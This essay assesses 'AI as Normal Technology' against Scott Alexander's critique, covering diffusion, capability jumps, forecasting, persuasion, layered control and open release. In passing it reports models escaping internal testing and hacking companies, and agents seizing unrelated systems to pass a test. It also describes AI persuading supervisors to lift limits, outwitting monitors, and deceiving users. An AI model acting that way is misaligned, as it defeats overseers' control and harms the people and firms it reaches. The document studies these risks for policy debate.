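The essay's case for resilience draws on Marchant and Stevens, who compare four ways to govern a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution apply before harm occurs, while liability and resilience mainly address harm afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Marchant and Stevens that the risks of AI are too hard to identify in advance for risk analysis or precaution to work well. Fast uptake strengthens this argument because researchers would have less time to study a new use before it became common.

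Resilience still needs preparation, and some measures take much longer than others. A government can introduce incident reporting within months, but the essay's recommendations to strengthen the free press, protect workers and hire technical experts may take many years to carry out. If consequential uses spread in two or three years, only the quickest measures will be ready.

Alexander also questions whether decentralisation makes society more resilient. He argues that a government that suddenly had to tighten sanctions on terrorist groups would find this easier with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. Similarly, regulators could change the behaviour of five AI developers faster than that of thousands of independent ones. This ability to act quickly matters more when uptake is fast, although Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a failure at one dominant company could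 affect everyone. Fast uptake does not make permanent nonproliferation easier to enforce, but it strengthens the case for temporary restrictions, because a few extra months help more when defenders have only a few years.

Kapoor and colleagues want to remove some of the barriers that slow AI's effects. In November 2026 they announced STABL, a non-profit research organisation that will study these barriers and how to reform institutions. For example, if clinical trials delay new medicines, they want to know whether testing could be faster. "AI as Normal Technology" also recommends workforce training, open government data and clearer liability rules, which would help AI spread.

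Success would therefore shorten the time that Narayanan and Kapoor's safety argument relies on. They argue that governments don't have to choose between regulation and diffusion, and cite the 2000 US law that made electronic signatures valid and helped people trust online business. A better drug regulator could likewise approve good medicines sooner and still stop dangerous ones. But if governments remove delays before they improve safeguards, they will create the fast uptake that their institutions are least prepared for.

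## If abilities jump, which risk conclusions still hold

After a capability jump, institutions may not know what AI can do, whereas they at least know this when uptake is fast. Narayanan and Kapoor reject "fast takeoff" scenarios, but they accept that AI methods can improve suddenly. Scott Alexander, replying for the AI Futures Project, doesn't predict a literal break in the curve either. He compares progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each millimetre is barely higher than the last. A continuous rise can therefore still count as a jump if an ability grows a great deal between one meeting of a regulator and the next.

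### Where the new ability appears

Whether slow diffusion delays the effects of a jump depends on where the new ability first appears:

| Where it appears | What must happen before it affects outsiders | Does slow diffusion help? |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a laboratory, before release | Nothing, if the AI can act over a network | Only against effects that need customers |
| In a new product that nobody uses yet | People must buy it, learn it and give it work | Yes, unless a few users can do the harm |
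| In a new model placed in widely used services | The developer switches models | Hardly |

The normal-technology view fits new products best. If a company released an AI system that ran a hospital pharmacy far better than any pharmacist, hospitals would still have to test it, pay for it, connect it to their records and decide who was responsible for its mistakes.

Replacing a model skips most of those steps. Suppose an insurer has spent two years connecting an AI agent to its claims system and now lets it pay claims under $500 without approval. When the developer replaces the model, the connection, the permission and the staff's trust stay in place, but the two years of good results came from a model the insurer no longer uses. The new model may make fewer errors and still fail in ways the staff have never seen. The insurer could keep the old version while it tested the new one, but Anthropic's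 paying customers upgrade quickly, which suggests that few firms wait long.

On jumps inside a laboratory, a speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* argues that a company with the best model on its own server has only part of what it needs, because armies, governments and firms would still face serious difficulties in putting the model to use. This is a good reason to doubt that the first company with such a model would take over the economy at once, but it does not address harm that starts in the laboratory. The break-in at Hugging Face began there, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, reported that models from Anthropic as well as OpenAI had escaped internal testing and hacked companies.

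Alexander also thinks AI could transform the world even if only the AI companies, the government and the military adopt it. He expects a company with superintelligence to use it to remove other barriers to diffusion, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. That expectation assumes that AI can become much better than people at persuasion, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny.

### Mathematics in 2026

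AI abilities in mathematics have already jumped. In the LessWrong forum post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

The jump counts against a prediction in the original essay. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI can "blow past human performance" in few real intellectual tasks, because human limits are rarely as severe as they are in chess. Research mathematics is a real intellectual task, and a much broader one than chess. They could reply that they were comparing AI alone with people using AI, and that a mathematician who guides an AI system counts as a person using AI. This reply is fair as long as the mathematician contributes something the AI could not. If the mathematician only chooses a problem and starts the system, the prediction holds only because it defines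 human performance to include the AI's work.

In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan explained that progress differs so much between fields because AI is much better at tasks whose results someone can check. He called creativity the "epitome of an unverifiable task" and thought language models were nowhere near making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries, except possibly in narrow areas of mathematics. Five months later, the exceptions in mathematics no longer looked narrow. His explanation has held up better than his forecast, because a proof is unusually easy to check and needs no patients, factories or permits.

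A jump in AI's mathematical ability also changes very little by itself in a bank or a hospital, as the normal-technology view implies. It is dangerous in the few areas where a theorem can be applied immediately, such as encryption.

### Can AI forecast elections better than people?

Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that evidence could prove wrong. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In both comparisons, the trained people may work in teams and use simple automated tools.

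Their reason is that some tasks have a high "irreducible error", which no amount of intelligence can remove, and that people are already close to it. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, makes the idea precise. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the best possible estimate from the available information is *q*, the expected score is

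*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first term is the irreducible error, and the second is the error the forecaster adds. For an event with a 30% chance, the first term is 0.21. A forecaster who says 40% adds only 0.01, so a perfect forecaster would do only slightly better.

Alexander agrees that forecasting is a good example, but sees no reason to put the limit at the human level. In 1980, he argues, people would have taken professional pundits for the best possible forecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock then identified "superforecasters", who did better, and later methods of combining forecasts did better again. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never thought the limit was fixed. Better polls and training raise it, and people can use both. They claim that forecasting differs from chess because even a huge amount of extra computation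 improves forecasts only a little.

New information lowers the irreducible error, the floor in the formula. Suppose it shows that the 30% event is one of two equally likely cases, with chances of 10% and 50%. The irreducible error then falls from 0.21 to an average of 0.17, a much larger gain than correcting the forecaster's mistake would bring. So the dispute is mostly about who can find such information first, and whether people using AI would find it as quickly as AI working alone.

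ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares how well AI models and people predict future events. In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, after adjusting for question difficulty. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. Extending the trend, the institute expected models to match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Many of the questions concern prices, temperatures and other data series rather than geopolitics. A tie would still be consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not pull clearly ahead, but any further gain relative to superforecasters would start to count against it.

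### Persuading people against their interests

The prediction about persuasion matters more for safety. Narayanan and Kapoor write that controlling AI is much easier if concerns about superhuman persuasion are unfounded, since a persuasive system could talk its supervisors into removing its limits.

*AI as Normal Technology* specifies that persuasion must work against a person's own interests. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, for example, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others donated a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do voluntarily. These results show little about whether AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous.

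The same objection applies to *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), because participants lost nothing by changing their minds. In the experiment, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had some personal details about its opponent, it was the more persuasive debater 64% of the time, excluding ties.

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) came closer to the condition. Participants were paid for accuracy on a quiz while a persuader, either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for a particular answer. The human persuaders could also earn money for persuading them. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, participants chose it about 46% of the time if the persuader was the AI and 35% if it was a person, and the AI's success lowered participants' earnings.

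This is evidence against the prediction but does not refute it, because the participants did not know they were acting against their interests, the sums were small, and the human persuaders were not trained professionals. However, confidence tricksters work in much the same way, by making a bad choice look like a good one. The model was also old by late 2026, and an AI system only as persuasive as a good salesman could hold millions of conversations at once.

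### Intelligence and power

Both predictions rest on a disagreement about superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor think intelligence is the wrong thing to measure, because nobody can place different species or machines on a single scale of it. They focus on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have almost the same biology as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. In that sense, they are already superintelligent compared with those ancestors. The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), an October interview with Narayanan, is named after this distinction.

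Alexander answers with a half-joking 2017 paper that uses the same kind of reasoning to prove that no machine can be larger than a person. Size is also hard to define across species. Whether a long, thin snake is larger than a human depends on the measure, but a jumbo jet is plainly larger. He thinks intelligence works the same way. Mozart was clearly cleverer than a tree shrew, even though people can argue about whether he was cleverer than Einstein.

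Alexander also disputes the limits on how fast AI can learn from the real world. Driverless cars took two decades to learn what a teenager learns in a few months of irregular practice. He thinks this shows that current AI needs far more data than a person, and he sees no reason why that should last. If AI came to learn as efficiently as teenagers, the long cycle of testing and improvement that Narayanan and Kapoor describe could become much shorter.

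Narayanan and Kapoor declined to reply point by point because they think Alexander misunderstands the disagreement. He discusses how far evolution pushed the human brain, but they deny that human ability depends mainly on the brain. They also put more weight on obstacles outside the AI system than on recursive self-improvement, which he treats as the central issue. Their complaint about biology is justified, since their essay had a whole section on it. But Alexander's argument about learning from less data does address outside obstacles, because it concerns how much real-world experience an AI system needs, and the guide doesn't answer it.

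In his keynote, Narayanan separated four achievements that people often treat as one: AI that builds its successor, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. None implies any of the others. For example, superintelligence could not cure cancer in a laboratory, because clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients. It also could not forecast the exact weather a year ahead, because tiny differences in today's conditions grow too large.

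These examples all concern benefits or knowledge. Proving a drug safe takes years of cooperation from patients and doctors, but breaking into a computer requires nobody's consent. External limits therefore slow useful applications of a powerful AI system more than some harmful ones.

Alexander adds that AI could be dangerous without exceeding the best human minds, if it matched them, worked many times faster, and existed in as many copies as a company could run. At ten times human speed, 100,000 copies would do as much work as a million people. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction helps here, because those copies would have little power if they had no money, no accounts and no way to act outside the company. This supports strict limits, but it also means that safety would depend heavily on them.

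Narayanan sees the future as a race between people using AI and AI acting alone, and thinks people can win because every improvement in AI also improves what they can do with it. But this assumes people get the full help of their AI systems. If a system deceives the people who rely on it, its abilities shouldn't be counted as theirs. The premise that AI will not outgrow people using AI therefore depends on their AI being trustworthy, which is close to the alignment that Narayanan and Kapoor hoped to do without.

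### The conclusions under each kind of jump

The table assumes a jump large enough to outrun the institutions involved. The entries are judgements and would be milder for a smaller jump.

| Conclusion | Jump inside a laboratory | Jump in a new product | Jump through a model swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets and safety rules can manage accidents | Weak | Holds | Weak unless firms test again |
| Sector rules can stop races to cut corners | Fails for races between developers | Holds where a regulator can act | Holds where a regulator can act |
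| Downstream defences are the best answer to misuse | Holds if defenders get access first | Weak online, stronger for physical weapons | Weak online, stronger for physical weapons |
| Testing and control will prevent catastrophic misalignment | Only buys time | Holds if trust grows in steps | Fails if old permissions carry over |
| Systemic harms matter more than catastrophic ones | Doubtful | Holds if the first two safeguards do | Doubtful |
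| Resilience is better than nonproliferation | Holds, except for open release | Holds, except for open release | Holds, except for open release |

Whether the conclusions about accidents hold after a jump in abilities depends largely on how a firm limits its AI systems. If the payment system itself blocks an agent from paying claims of $500 or more, the agent cannot pay one of $50,000, however capable it becomes. Supervision by simpler, more reliable AI systems is more fragile, because a jump widens the gap in ability between the supervisor and the system it monitors, and the supervisor may no longer be able to interpret that system's behaviour. Firms can partly address this by giving each new model fewer permissions until it has its own track record.

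Sector rules that regulate results hold up quite well after a jump. A limit on crashes, for example, applies whatever software a car runs. Narayanan and Kapoor worried less about races to develop models because they expected harm to come from deployment, but that reasoning fails if the jump happens inside a laboratory. Narayanan still rejects the idea of an AI "Manhattan Project", since no single milestone would give a country the economic rewards. He is probably right about the rewards, but a government might race for a military or hacking advantage that takes far fewer users to exploit.

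A jump inside a laboratory can be the least harmful kind for misuse, because the developer may give defenders the model before attackers have anything similar. Anthropic tried this with the model it used to find software flaws. An open release gives both sides the ability at the same time. For biological weapons, "AI as Normal Technology" argued that AI is no more to blame than the internet, where information about them is already widely available. That comparison would be much weaker for a model that could guide a novice through the practical work. Checks on dangerous materials would still help, though they would have to stop more people.

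Systemic harms would get worse too. Job losses from a new product would still depend on employers adopting it, but at firms already reorganised around AI, a new model could replace the old one and take over workers' tasks. A jump inside one company would also concentrate power, which Narayanan and Kapoor count as a systemic harm. They expect systemic harms to be extremely serious, though unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. But concentrated power is hard to separate from catastrophe once one company has abilities that nobody outside can match.

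### Control against a more capable opponent

Alexander accepts that control is an important part of safety while AI is close to human level. In *AI 2027*, a mediocre control system holds long enough for humanity to find something better. But he doubts that control alone can work for long, and borrows a joke about computer security from the computer scientist James Mickens: a good password is probably enough against ordinary criminals, but nothing is enough against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Spy agencies therefore work hard to make sure their own agents are loyal, which is a form of alignment.

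Narayanan and Kapoor rely on several layers of defence, so that one failure does not lead to disaster. If three layers each fail independently 10% of the time, all three fail together in one case in 1,000. If a jump in abilities raises each failure rate to 50%, all three fail in one case in eight, 125 times as often. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because an opponent that understands the whole system can look for one weakness that defeats every layer, such as a stolen administrator password.

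Some limits on an AI depend less on outwitting it. A system with no network connection and no credentials cannot send money, whatever it plans. But people want to use capable systems for tasks that need them, and the tests at OpenAI showed that a ban on internet access can fail.

Narayanan also argues that people should never hand over so much power. In his keynote, he called a future in which AI owns and runs companies dystopian even if the AI is aligned, and he accused those who treat it as inevitable of working against safety. This is a strong reason to keep legal ownership and hiring in human hands, but doing so protects much less against power that an AI system takes without permission than against power that people give it.

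Control without alignment can therefore still work after a small jump in abilities. After a large jump, control would still be useful because it slows things down and leaves evidence, but it could no longer justify neglecting alignment.

### Is "speculative" still a fair label?

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative because the true risk may be zero, and research could show whether it is. Alexander thinks the distinction between speculative and ordinary risks is incoherent. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 below 16%, and another quarter put it above 40%. If estimates that vary this much count as real probabilities, he sees no reason to treat AI risk differently.

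That objection does not quite succeed, because forecasters who disagree about the likelihood of nuclear war still agree that it is above zero, whereas people often disagree about whether misalignment poses any risk at all. Alexander makes a stronger point when he notes that Narayanan and Kapoor treat the erosion of social trust as a serious risk. Nobody knows whether AI will erode trust or strengthen it, so that risk is also speculative by Narayanan and Kapoor's own definition.

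Alexander is also right that uncertainty about a danger is a reason to prepare for it. In early March 2020, some people expected a pandemic because COVID-19 cases were growing, while others thought this required too many unproven assumptions. The cautious response was to prepare. Alexander reads "AI as Normal Technology" as advice to pay less attention to speculative risks, though he admits that it doesn't explicitly recommend this. Its policy chapter calls for research and for measures that help under either view.

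A jump in abilities affects the label "speculative" mainly by shortening the time available for research. Astronomers had about seven years to measure the path of the asteroid YR4 before it could have hit the Earth. If an asteroid might arrive next month, its path is just as knowable in principle, but the measurements may come too late. Since the essay appeared, the agents at OpenAI have taken over systems unrelated to their assigned tasks because this helped them pass a test, which is a small version of what the paperclip thought experiment describes. This makes it harder to believe that the true risk is zero, though it doesn't show that a catastrophe is possible. "Speculative" still accurately describes what researchers don't know, but it would be a poor reason to delay the research.

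### Open release is the hardest mistake to undo

Of the recommendations, resilience depends on the fewest predictions, which makes it valuable if abilities jump. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* published forecasts that Narayanan and Kapoor call eerily accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society, as Kokotajlo has conceded. Even someone who foresaw a jump would probably not know which institutions it would affect first.

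Open release is the exception. Narayanan and Kapoor favour it because it spreads power, gives defenders access and lets outside researchers study risks. They acknowledge, though, that a company can more easily monitor how people use a closed model. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) goes further and calls concentrated power the greatest risk. He argues that defending critical infrastructure requires broad access to AI.

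These arguments are good for models whose abilities people understand, but much weaker just after a jump, when nobody yet knows what a model can do. If a government delays a harmless release by six months, researchers and small companies lose six months, but if a developer releases a dangerous model, everyone who downloads it can keep it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't trust estimates of the probability of catastrophe, so they cannot settle the matter by weighing one harm against the other. But the open release of a model far beyond earlier ones fails their own test, that a policy should do no harm if its assumptions prove wrong. If a dangerous jump had occurred, open release would be the worst mistake of all the essay's recommendations, because no later policy could reverse it.

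This does not justify a general ban on open models. Alexander rejects banning them while leaving companies alone, and he expects closed corporate models to become dangerous long before open ones do. If he is right, developers of open models could wait until outsiders had studied a closed model of similar ability, and they would lose little by waiting.

Keeping the most powerful AI inside a few companies has its own danger. In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor warned that some measures meant to centralise control would give AI systems more autonomy and more access to data, and so more power. One example was a developer that runs large "AI organizations" under its own control, alongside ordinary ones. A jump in abilities inside such a company would reach thousands of connected agents at once, and outsiders might not know about it.

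The essay advises governments to pursue open release cautiously "for now" and to improve their readiness to change course, but it does not say what should trigger the change or what readiness would involve. RAND, an American research organisation, has since supplied some of these details. According to Clark's summary in *Import AI 473* (2026), RAND advises the United States to spend money now to keep its options open, because nobody knows how the next phase of AI will unfold. The measures include emergency plans, regulators with technical expertise, ways to verify international agreements, and tools for understanding the most advanced systems at home and abroad. Governments would need those tools first, because they cannot respond to a jump in abilities that only one company has seen.
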